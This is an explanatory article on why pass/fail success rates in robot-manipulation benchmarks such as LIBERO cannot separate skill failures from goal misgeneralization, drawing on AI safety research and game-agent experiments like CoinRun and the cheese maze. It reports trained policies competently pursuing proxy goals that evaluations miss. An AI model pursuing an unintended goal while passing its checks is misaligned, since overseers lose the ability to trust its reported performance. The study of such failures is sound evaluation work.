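# Why task-success metrics in robotics hide competent pursuit of an unintended goal

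## What a robot's success rate records, and two ways a robot can fail

Researchers who teach robots to handle objects usually report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed its assigned task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant metric in the field. It is simple to compute and lets laboratories compare their robots. But because each trial counts only as 1 or 0, the rate leaves out everything the robot did in the trials it failed, and robots fail for quite different reasons.

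Suppose a plate, a bowl and a small cabinet stand on a table in front of a robot arm, and someone gives the instruction "put the plate on the cabinet". One robot reaches for the plate, gets a poor grip on the rim and drops it. Another picks up the bowl smoothly and sets it down on top of the cabinet. Both score 0. The first robot went for the right object but could not hold it, so more practice with plates would probably help. The second robot already grips, lifts and places well, and more practice at those skills would not correct its choice of object.

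### How a benchmark trial runs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Much of the research on this problem uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each task by a distribution of starting states and a goal predicate. The simulator runs this predicate as a test on the state of the objects, and the test returns 1 or 0.

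The example file for the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" lists the furniture and objects (a table, a cabinet, a bowl and a plate), marks the small area of the table where each one starts, and includes the instruction as a line of text. It ends with the goal, which is met only when the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it.

When a trial begins, the simulator places the objects somewhere within their patches. The robot's control program then receives camera images, joint readings and the instruction, and returns a movement. This repeats while the simulator keeps testing the goal. The trial ends in success if both conditions become true, or in failure if it reaches the step limit first. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter limits of between 220 and 520 steps, depending on the group of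 tasks.

The goal in that example file does not include the plate. A robot that spent the trial setting the bowl neatly on the plate would leave the goal conditions false, as would a robot that never moved.

The last step is averaging. For N trials,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{trial } i \text{ succeeded}],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task; 50 is now common. *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) gives a typical case: its robot program succeeded in 1,976 of 2,000 trials, 50 on each of 40 tasks, for a rate of 98.8%. The other 24 trials could be 24 dropped objects, 24 tidy deliveries of the wrong object, or any mixture. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, make the same point about their own results. They decline to blame perception, planning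 or control for a failure unless someone has gone through the individual trials and labelled them.

A trial can also score zero because the model reached its limit on text. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports LIBERO results for a general vision-language model that controls the robot arm while reasoning in text. On two of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, 19% and 33% of its trials ended for this reason.

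With a physical robot, a person often judges success by eye because there is no simulator state to test, and can only approximately restore the starting positions between trials. The success rate is calculated the same way as in simulation.

### How the robot learns what to do

The control program in these experiments is a policy, a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and any instruction into movements. The network learns to do this from data in one of two main ways.

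In imitation learning, people first steer the robot through the task. For LIBERO, human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, using a three-dimensional mouse to move the simulated arm. Training then adjusts the network until, given what the robot observed at some moment in a demonstration, it outputs roughly the movement the human made next. Training doesn't use the goal predicate, and nothing else in the procedure specifies what the movements were for.

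Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy tries movements, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike in imitation learning, the goal enters training directly, through the reward. But if the only reward comes from completing the whole task, a robot moving at random almost never earns one and has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues chose imitation for that reason.

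Most policies now tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language network that has learned from internet-scale data to connect pictures with words, and is then trained further to output robot actions. According to Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, the pretrained network provides knowledge of objects and instructions that no collection of robot recordings could supply alone. The VLA they study, DeepThinkVLA, outputs ten actions at a time, each with seven components, then processes a new camera image before outputting the next ten. Other VLAs common in this research are OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and the π series (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5). Researchers normally train a VLA further on LIBERO's demonstrations before testing it on LIBERO.

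Simulated practice is cheap and doesn't damage hardware, so many groups train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. This is hard because real camera images never quite match rendered ones, and real objects slip, bend and stick in ways the simulator only approximates. A difference between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift. Moving from simulation to reality is a large shift, while smaller ones include a new lamp over the table or an instruction the policy has never received.

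### Capability failure and goal failure

The robot that dropped the plate had a capability failure, meaning it did not achieve the intended goal because its skill failed. The robot that delivered the bowl had a goal failure, because it skillfully pursued an outcome other than the intended one.

A robot's "goal" here means the outcome its movements reliably bring about across different starting positions and small disturbances, whether or not the network has wishes or understanding. One trial is therefore weak evidence of a goal, since a robot that delivers the bowl once may have done so by accident. If it delivers the bowl repeatedly, wherever the bowl starts, then delivering the bowl is its goal in this sense.

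Goal failures can stay hidden throughout training. Suppose every demonstration that ended on top of the cabinet involved the bowl. "Put the requested object on the cabinet" and "put the bowl on the cabinet" then require the same movements, and a network imitates the demonstrator equally well whichever goal it has learned. The second is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Only a new request, such as the one for the plate, reveals which goal the network learned. When a distribution shift exposes a goal failure, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization.

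The distinction comes from AI safety research and predates most of the robot experiments that bear on it. It grew out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a report about trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Vladimir Mikulik, who worked on the report, proposed a related idea the same year in a short note on "2-D robustness". He suggested two scales, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions and one for whether its objective does. People had generally treated robustness as a single scale, running from systems that break in new conditions to systems that keep working. With two scales, more robustness is not always better. Mikulik argued that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation is preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Paul Christiano had already made a similar distinction between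 benign and malign failures.

The single scale can be measured in an obvious way, by how far performance drops outside the training conditions. Mikulik knew of no comparable way to measure the two scales separately, a weakness that the note also acknowledged and that robotics now shares.

The terminology for these failures changed between 2020 and 2022. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, November 2020) defined "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". Koch, Langosco and colleagues adopted the second term in a June 2021 post about game-playing agents, which described "objective robustness failures". The conference version of that work, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), replaced that phrase with "goal misgeneralization", a term taken from Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper's general illustration, which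 could describe a robot, is an agent that still steers skilfully around obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. The conference slides show the opposite case, an agent whose capabilities fail when the contrast of its video image changes.

Robotics papers seldom use this vocabulary. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual failures" for cases where a VLA ignores a new instruction and carries out a task it learned in that scene. Zhang and colleagues use the term "shortcuts". Both terms describe much the same robots as "goal failure" does, but neither means exactly the same thing. "Shortcut", for example, refers to what drives the behaviour rather than the outcome it leads to.

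### LIBERO and its four suites

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study whether a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps its old skills and picks up new ones faster. They designed groups of tasks, called suites, to isolate the kinds of knowledge involved. The full benchmark has 130 tasks, but work on VLAs mostly uses 40 of them, in four suites of ten, and typically tests a policy on the tasks it has just trained on.

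Within a task, the layout barely changes from one trial to the next, because every object starts in its own small patch. The suites differ in how much the layout gives away about the task. Trinh and colleagues worked this out from the benchmark's task files:

| Suite | What the ten tasks require | Scenes | What the instruction has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A black bowl on the plate, with two identical bowls present | One, arranged differently for each task | Which of the two bowls |
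| Object | A named item in the basket | Ten, one per task | Which item |
| Goal | Ten different outcomes | One, identical for all ten tasks | The task itself |
| Long | Longer jobs, nearly all with two or more conditions | Nine | Little, except in the one scene that has two tasks |

In Spatial, Object and most of Long, a policy could in principle recognise the task from the first camera image, without using the instruction. If a particular arrangement of bowls and landmarks has always gone with the same target bowl, the policy could choose that bowl from the arrangement alone.

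In Goal, by contrast, the ten tasks share the same furniture and the same objects in the same places. The robot may have to open the middle drawer of the cabinet, turn on the stove, put the wine bottle on the rack or put the cream cheese in the bowl. The starting image is compatible with all of these. Only the instruction identifies the task, so a policy that ignored it could do no better than guess.

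Even so, a policy may need to understand less language to score well on Goal than it seems. It has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, which it could do by treating each one as a label. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this in 2023. They replaced the instructions with labels such as "Task 5", which don't describe the task, and found no statistically significant difference in performance. However, they ran the test on Long, where the scene reveals most of the task, and used much smaller networks than today's VLAs, so the result doesn't establish how current models use instructions.

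Scores on the four suites have climbed quickly. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports an average of 76.5% for OpenVLA, published in 2024, and 98.9% for the paper's own model. Wang and colleagues ran six publicly released systems, four of them VLAs, for 6,000 trials each. All the averages fell between 96.5% and 98.1%, and the gaps between some adjacent averages were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. *LangForce* (2026) describes the benchmark as largely saturated, with highly similar training and test environments.

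An average of 97% is good evidence of skill. No policy opens drawers and stacks bowls thousands of times by luck, so a VLA with that score can carry out the 40 tasks it practised, from starting positions close to the ones it practised from. It is much less clear what else the score shows. One of the ten Goal tasks is to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and another is to push the plate to the front of the stove. None of the ten involves putting the plate on the cabinet, so a robot that would put the bowl there when asked for the plate could still have a near-perfect score.

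## Why one pass/fail score cannot tell the two failures apart

A failed trial adds 0 to the success rate whether the robot delivered the wrong object or never moved. To see how much that leaves open, sort the trials by what the robot completed. Let S be the share in which it completed the intended task, and W the share in which it completed a different task that the scene also allowed. If each trial ends at the first completed task, no trial counts twice, and the share in which the robot completed anything at all is

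$$C = S + W.$$

The any-task completion rate, C, is the share of trials in which the robot completes either the intended task (S) or an unintended one (W). The remaining 1 − C are drops, stalls and attempts that ran out of time. A success rate gives only S, so W could be anything from 0 to 1 − S.

### Two robots with the same score

Imagine two robots that attempt 100 trials each:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
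|---|---|---|
| Completed the requested task | 40 | 40 |
| Delivered the wrong object | 0 | 55 |
| Dropped an object | 50 (always the right one) | 5 |
| Stalled | 10 | 0 |
| Success rate, S | 40% | 40% |
| Any-task completion, C | 40% | 95% |
| Share of completed tasks that were the requested one, S/C | 100% | 42% |

C roughly measures a robot's skill, and S/C roughly measures whether the robot applies that skill to the requested task. Robot A finishes fewer than half its trials, but it does the requested task whenever it finishes. Robot B almost always finishes a task, but more often than not it is the wrong one.

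Running more trials would not help tell the two failures apart. With 40 successes in 100 trials, the usual 95% margin of error on S is about 10 percentage points. Ten thousand trials would reduce it to about 1 point, but W could still be anything from 0 to roughly 60%.

C and S/C also leave out useful information. A robot that picks up the wrong object and then drops it adds to neither S nor W, although it chose wrongly. That is a reason to record target selection, meaning which object the robot commits to, separately from whether it finishes. C and S/C also don't show which objects made up the 55 wrong deliveries. If all 55 were the bowl, Robot B would seem to have a goal, whereas 55 assorted objects would look more like guessing. Even a consistent wrong choice has more than one possible cause. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may commit to the wrong object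 because it misperceived the candidates or because it disregarded the instruction.

OpenVLA's failures changed from all stalls to all completions of a forbidden task when its instructions changed. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, checked all ten goal predicates of LIBERO's Goal suite throughout every trial to see which task, if any, the robot completed. Given ordinary instructions, OpenVLA succeeded in 78% of trials and stalled in all 79 of its failures, so W was zero. They then told it not to do a task, as in "do not put the bowl on the stove". It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and stalled in the other 25. Only the stalls complied with the instruction, so a pass/fail score would have counted trials in which the robot completed no task as successes.

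### When an unintended goal earns a pass

Pursuit of the wrong goal can also count as success in S. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver the bowl, and it always does so, whatever the request. If a fraction q of the test's requests are for the bowl, then S = q and W = 1 − q, so the robot's success rate measures the mix of requests in the test. When q is 1, the robot scores 100%, the same as a robot that follows instructions perfectly.

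Li and colleagues found something similar in simulation when they tested twelve policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, in new scenes where the instruction determined which object to take. The success rate was 77.0% in a scene that called for the smaller of the candidate blocks, which the policies tended to pick anyway, and 1.2% in a scene that called for the block on the plate, which they tended not to pick. In 71.8% of the failures in the second scene, the robot moved only a wrong object, so grasping difficulty cannot account for most of the gap, although a block on a plate may well be harder to grasp. Li and colleagues conclude that success in such scenes reflects whether the preferred object happens to be the target.

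The scoring rule was correct in the first scene, since the robot did pick the smaller block. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) deals with a different problem, in which the rule passes a trial that did not satisfy the instruction. In one example, the robot is told to shake a bottle, and the simulator reports success once the robot has lifted it 3 cm without shaking it. Correcting the rule would remove that error, but it would not help with the robot that always takes the small block, because nothing in that trial went wrong.

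S/C also cannot tell the two robots apart if the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same action in every trial, because W is then zero and S/C is 100% for both. Only trials in which the two goals call for different actions can distinguish the robots.

### Why training leaves the goal open

Such trials are often missing from training too, as in the demonstrations where only the bowl ever went on the cabinet. Both goals then fit the data equally well, so the intended one cannot have a lower loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

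*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can perform equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal, but this argument doesn't establish how often it will.

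The two goals need not fit the data equally well for this to be a problem. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, worked out how much a robot policy loses by ignoring its instruction altogether. Write *a* for the demonstrator's action, *v* for the camera image and *ℓ* for the instruction. The entropy H(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image and the instruction are known, and it is also the lowest average loss that a policy using both can reach. A policy that uses only the image can get down to H(*a* | *v*). The difference between them is

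$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The equality holds because, given the image, the instruction provides exactly as much information about the action as the action provides about the instruction. The inequality holds because the action cannot remove more uncertainty about the instruction than the image leaves. So if the image nearly determines the instruction, with H(*ℓ* | *v*) at most a small ε, a policy that ignores language can come within ε of the best possible loss.

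Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that this condition holds in most VLA datasets. Each demonstration has many camera frames but only one instruction, and frames from different tasks rarely look alike. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. In LIBERO's Object suite, each task has its own scene, so ε is practically zero. In the Goal suite, the first image fits ten equally common tasks, which leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction. But once the demonstrator's arm is halfway to the wine bottle, the task is clear from the image. The average over all frames is therefore much lower than 3.3 bits, and the few early frames in which the robot has to choose between tasks contribute only a small part of the loss.

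On its own, the inequality supports only the claim that ignoring the instruction barely raises the training loss. A network could still use the instruction, for example because its pretraining had already tied words to objects. *LangForce* derives the same bound but makes the stronger claim that, when the scene determines the instruction, a model cannot learn any dependence on language beyond what the image already supplies. *APT* (2026) adds that training is biased towards the vision-only policy because it is simpler.

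The RoboTwin policies suggest that this does happen. In the block tasks on which Li and colleagues based their test scenes, each training task had one fixed goal, so a policy never needed the instruction to choose between objects. Yet in a scene with three colours, a policy called LingBot-VA followed every colour request from all ten starting states, and π0.5 did so from six. Both had reportedly trained on the same demonstrations as policies that did not follow colour, so the difference probably came from something else about the networks or their earlier training.

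Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, even when the reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. When the cheese is there, every ideal route to the corner is also an ideal route to the cheese. The paper calls such a maze "non-distinguishing" because it gives no training signal against heading for the corner.

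A few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the reward is scaled so that a policy can earn at most 1 in any maze, and a fraction α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best policy's. In practice, training stops before the policy is perfect. If training allows an average shortfall of ε, and α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse is an acceptable result.

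Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested domain randomization, a standard way to prepare for sim-to-real transfer that trains a policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulation. In two of their three simple grid worlds, it kept producing agents with the proxy goal until levels that distinguish the two goals made up about 10% of training. In the third, about 1% was enough. Variety in training therefore helps only if it separates the two goals. Changing the lighting and friction a thousand times would not separate them if the robot is only ever asked for the bowl.

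### Two definitions and what they require

The two main formal definitions of goal misgeneralization both require evidence that a success rate doesn't provide. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a different prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if the model performs that goal's task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

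A low success rate shows only that a robot's behaviour does not fit the intended goal. To show that it fits another goal, an evaluator needs a second score that measures how well the robot achieves that other goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed such a score for their agents in levels where the true goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, and found that agents doing badly at the true goal earned high reward on the proxy. The evaluator also needs evidence that the robot could have done what it was asked to do.

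The definition in Langosco and colleagues leaves out that last requirement. It says a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it acts in a goal-directed way but earns low reward in the new environment. To decide whether a policy is goal-directed, they compare how well its path is explained by pursuit of some reward and by a fixed program with no goal. They could calculate this comparison exactly in a small grid world. An evaluator needs the robot's whole path and a list of goals it might have been pursuing. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such a list, with a sensible prior probability for each goal, is hard to draw up, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments.

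The two definitions can disagree about the same robot. Suppose the robot that puts the bowl on the cabinet when asked for the plate has only ever pushed plates, and would need long retraining to lift one. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the robot competently brings about an outcome that earns no reward. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the robot lacks a skill that the intended goal requires. Their stricter definition helps anyone planning a repair, because correcting the robot's choice of object would still leave it unable to lift the plate.

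Li and colleagues tested capability with an easier method than retraining every policy. They linked each new scene to the training tasks that used the same skills, and gave the policies those tasks with their familiar instructions. Nine of ten policies completed at least nine of the ten linked tasks in 70% or more of trials, so missing skill probably doesn't explain most of their failures in the new scenes. This is weaker evidence than Shah and colleagues ask for, though, because a robot may handle a block well in a familiar scene and less well in a new one.

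### Why partial credit does not settle it

Many robotics researchers already consider pass/fail scoring too crude. *RoboEval* (2025) observes that a smooth, robust policy can have the same success rate as an erratic, brittle one. The usual remedy is to give partial credit for each stage a robot completes. This seems to fully address the complaint, because a robot that grasps the right object and drops it would score higher than one that never reached for it.

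Partial credit works well for capability failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs on inserting a peg into a hole, and none succeeded in more than 3% of trials. Scoring each stage separately showed larger differences between them. OpenVLA-OFT grasped the peg in 47% of trials and aligned it with the hole in 19%, while π0.5 grasped it in 39% and never aligned it. These results suggested a problem with fine visual detail. Replacing the part of π0.5 that processes images, and leaving the rest unchanged, raised its grasps to 67% and its alignments to 32%.

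Goal failures are different because the stages belong to the requested task. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, splits each pick-and-place job into four events: the robot grasps the object, holds it over the destination, releases it and leaves it in the right place. By default, each event is worth a quarter of the job, and events count only if they involve the requested object.

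If an early drop earns either invented robot only the quarter for the grasp, Robot A gets 40 full marks and 50 quarters, an average of 0.525. Robot B gets 40 full marks and nothing for its 55 wrong deliveries. If the five objects it dropped were also the wrong ones, its average is 0.40. A third robot that completed 40 trials and sat motionless through the other 60 would also score 0.40, so partial credit doesn't separate it from Robot B. Partial credit does separate Robot A from Robot B, but misleadingly, because the robot that finishes 95% of its trials now looks less skilled than the one that finishes 40%.

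A robot that delivers the wrong object sometimes gets partial credit. If the task is to open a drawer and put the bowl in it, a robot that opens the drawer but puts the cream cheese in it gets credit for opening the drawer.

The real RoboLab scores are ambiguous in the same way. On complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of trials but had an average score of 0.44. Yang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that policies often partly understand a task and fail near the end. That is a reasonable explanation of the points the robot earned, but the points it missed are harder to interpret. In failed trials on simple tasks, its average score was 0.13, so it usually made little progress with the requested object, and the score cannot show whether it was stuck or doing something else. RoboLab does log every grasp of a wrong object as a separate event, and that log contains the evidence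 of a goal failure.

Sim-to-real work has adopted partial credit of the same kind. *HyperSim* (2026) supplements the success rate in physical robot trials with a target alignment rate, the share of trials in which the gripper reaches the correct position at the intended target. A robot that moved perfectly to the object next to the target would get no credit. Scores for motion quality have the opposite limitation, because they ignore the destination. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report a policy with a smoothness score of 0.90 on a task that it completed only 10% of the time. Smooth motion with little success is a reason to check what the robot was doing, which the two scores do not show.

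A partial-credit score could show goal failures if it also counted progress towards the other tasks in the scene. In simulation, this may take little more than running the existing goal predicates for those tasks, as Srivastava and Aqlan did.

### Why the repair depends on the kind of failure

Someone who knows only that both robots score 40% cannot tell how to improve them. If more gripping practice eliminated every drop, Robot A's successes would rise from 40 to 90. Robot B's successes would stay at 40 if its five drops involved wrong objects, and its wrong deliveries would rise from 55 to 60. If training instead taught each robot to choose the requested object and changed nothing else, Robot B could reach 95 successes or more. Robot A would gain nothing, since it already chooses correctly.

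In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make this argument for a system that plans using two learned models. One predicts what each action will lead to, and the other rates the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the ratings systematically favour the wrong outcome, better predictions also make the system more effective at bringing that outcome about. VLAs generally don't have these two separate models, so the example is only an analogy for them, and the arithmetic for Robot B doesn't depend on it.

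Li and colleagues had a separate vision-language agent choose the target and left a policy called DM0.5 to carry out the movement. They tested ten starting states in each of three scenes. On its own, DM0.5 did not follow the full set of instructions from any of them. When the agent chose the target, it did so from seven, six and three of the ten. The test covered one policy and few trials, and the policy still failed from many starting states. But choosing the target for it recovered much of the lost performance without improving its skill, which suggests that it had more skill in those scenes than its success rate indicated.

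Other repairs change the training. Shah and colleagues suggest adding situations where the intended and unintended goals diverge, though they note that anticipating all the relevant ones is hard. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) addresses policies that follow a visual cue even when it conflicts with the instruction. Its method, "task scrubbing", increases the influence of language while the model learns to predict actions, without removing anything from the image. There would be little reason to try this method on Robot A.

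Errors that arise while the robot is working need different corrections too. In *RoboThink* (2026), a reasoning agent watches the robot and has one channel for correcting a wrong goal and another for correcting a wrong movement. A wrong goal can come from a misheard request, such as when the robot fetches the cream cheese for someone who wanted the milk, so the fault is not necessarily in what the policy learned. Repeating the request correctly may not be enough, because the policy can follow the new instruction only from familiar states, and a robot halfway through fetching the cream cheese is no longer in one.

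## Experiments with game-playing agents that measured the wrong goal directly

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. The two kinds of failure are easier to separate in a game than in a robot, because an experimenter can move one object, leave the rest of the level alone and record where the agent goes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses one of these experiments, on a game called CoinRun, as its example of the problem.

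### Coins, cheese and keys

The games came from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of memorising a few routes. Each agent was a neural network that received the screen image and trained by reinforcement learning, normally on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

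"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted the two failures separately. It measured capability failures, runs in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels like those in training. It counted goal misgeneralization on levels with a moved coin, when the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Since an agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, the paper also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of levels missed the coin less often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on its movements.

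Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made agents go for the coin much more often, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

The agent's behaviour matched both "go right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment with a permeable wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right". The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly identified the wall as its destination.

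Two experiments used maze games to test other proxies. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped only a little, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

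In the other maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is a goal failure depends on what the designer wanted, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 follow-up, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the game and tested them over 10 million episodes. These agents had learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel of the image rather than by colour in general, and that channel could change when the same training started from a different random seed.

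In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

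### Testing whether behaviour is goal-directed

In these games, people watched the agents and judged that they were pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues' definition instead tests for goal-directedness with a calculation adapted from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It compares an "agent" explanation of a recorded path, which describes the system by a goal, with a "device" explanation, which describes it by a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

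In a grid maze, the device explanation is a rule that gives a move for each combination of what lies directly ahead and what the last move was. Orseau and colleagues use six kinds of square and four possible moves, which makes 24 combinations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. Their calculation allows for some deviations from each rule, then averages the probability of the recorded moves over all the rules to give $p_{\text{dev}}$.

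The agent explanation starts from a list of possible goals, in this case four coloured balloons. For each balloon, the calculation works out the best moves from every square. It then finds the probability of the recorded path for a system that usually makes a best move and sometimes makes a mistake, and averages over error rates and over the goals on the list. This gives $p_{\text{agt}}$. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

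$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}}{p_{\text{agt}} + p_{\text{dev}}}.$$

The probabilities are tiny, so it is easier to compare their negative logarithms, where a lower score means a better explanation. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. One that went straight to the magenta balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent, which makes the agent explanation more than 900 times as likely. Even a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away scored better as an agent.

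Langosco and colleagues applied this to a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. They scripted the paths to imitate different kinds of policy:

| Scripted policy | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of being an agent | Reaches the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust: takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | Yes |
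| Wrong place: takes the shortest path to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | Only by coincidence |
| Stuck: knows one route and moves at random when off it | 72 | 69 | 0.07 | Only if it stumbles onto the route |

The probability identifies the stuck policy, but it is the same for the robust policy and the one that goes to the wrong place, so only the reward distinguishes those two. The result for the stuck policy is also less decisive than it may seem, because neither explanation predicts random movement well and their scores are close.

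This shows that the calculation works on clean, scripted behaviour, but a robot would be harder to evaluate. Suppose a robot keeps reaching for the correct plate and dropping it. Its path fits a goal well but it earns little reward, so these two measurements alone would classify it as a case of goal misgeneralization. The evaluator would also have to check which goal explains the path best, which the same calculation can show by giving a probability for each goal on the list. The scripted maze didn't require this check because the agent had nothing to drop.

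The list of possible goals is a bigger problem. Orseau and colleagues recorded a system that headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When the list included only single, fixed goals, the system scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, and the lower score made it look like a device. When they allowed for switching, the same path scored 30.3 as an agent. But a very long list can also raise the agent score. With N equally likely goals, even a perfect match to one of them can add up to ln N, which is 1.4 for four balloons and about 6 for 400 squares. The objects on a kitchen table can be arranged in far more than 400 ways.

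*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. Later work used the best achievable performance as its reference point.

### Scoring the proxy goal as well

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

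$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta),$$

where π is the policy, θ is the level and V is the expected reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret takes account of levels that nobody could solve. In their version of the cheese game, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the levels where it could be anywhere. A mouse earns nothing in those levels, but its regret is zero.

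The three games were played on a 13-by-13 grid. Each had ordinary levels, where the true goal and the proxy goal call for much the same behaviour, and distinguishing levels, where they usually call for different behaviour. Each game also had a proxy return, which measured how well the agent achieved the proxy goal and was never used in training.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy return |
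|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 1 for reaching the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1 for reaching the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Average number of keys held |

For each trained agent, the researchers used batches of 256 levels to compare the true return on distinguishing levels, the proxy return on those same levels, and the true return on ordinary levels. The agents that pursued the proxy after domain randomization had a low true return and a high proxy return on distinguishing levels. Their true return on ordinary levels was also high, so they could still do the ordinary task.

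If agents were tested only on distinguishing levels, a badly trained agent could be mistaken for one that had learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues produced some badly trained agents in a side experiment, where a program called an adversary chose the training levels on which the agent got the least reward. In most runs of the corner game, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly on both ordinary and distinguishing levels. Their scores on distinguishing levels alone would have looked much like those of a mouse that always went to the corner.

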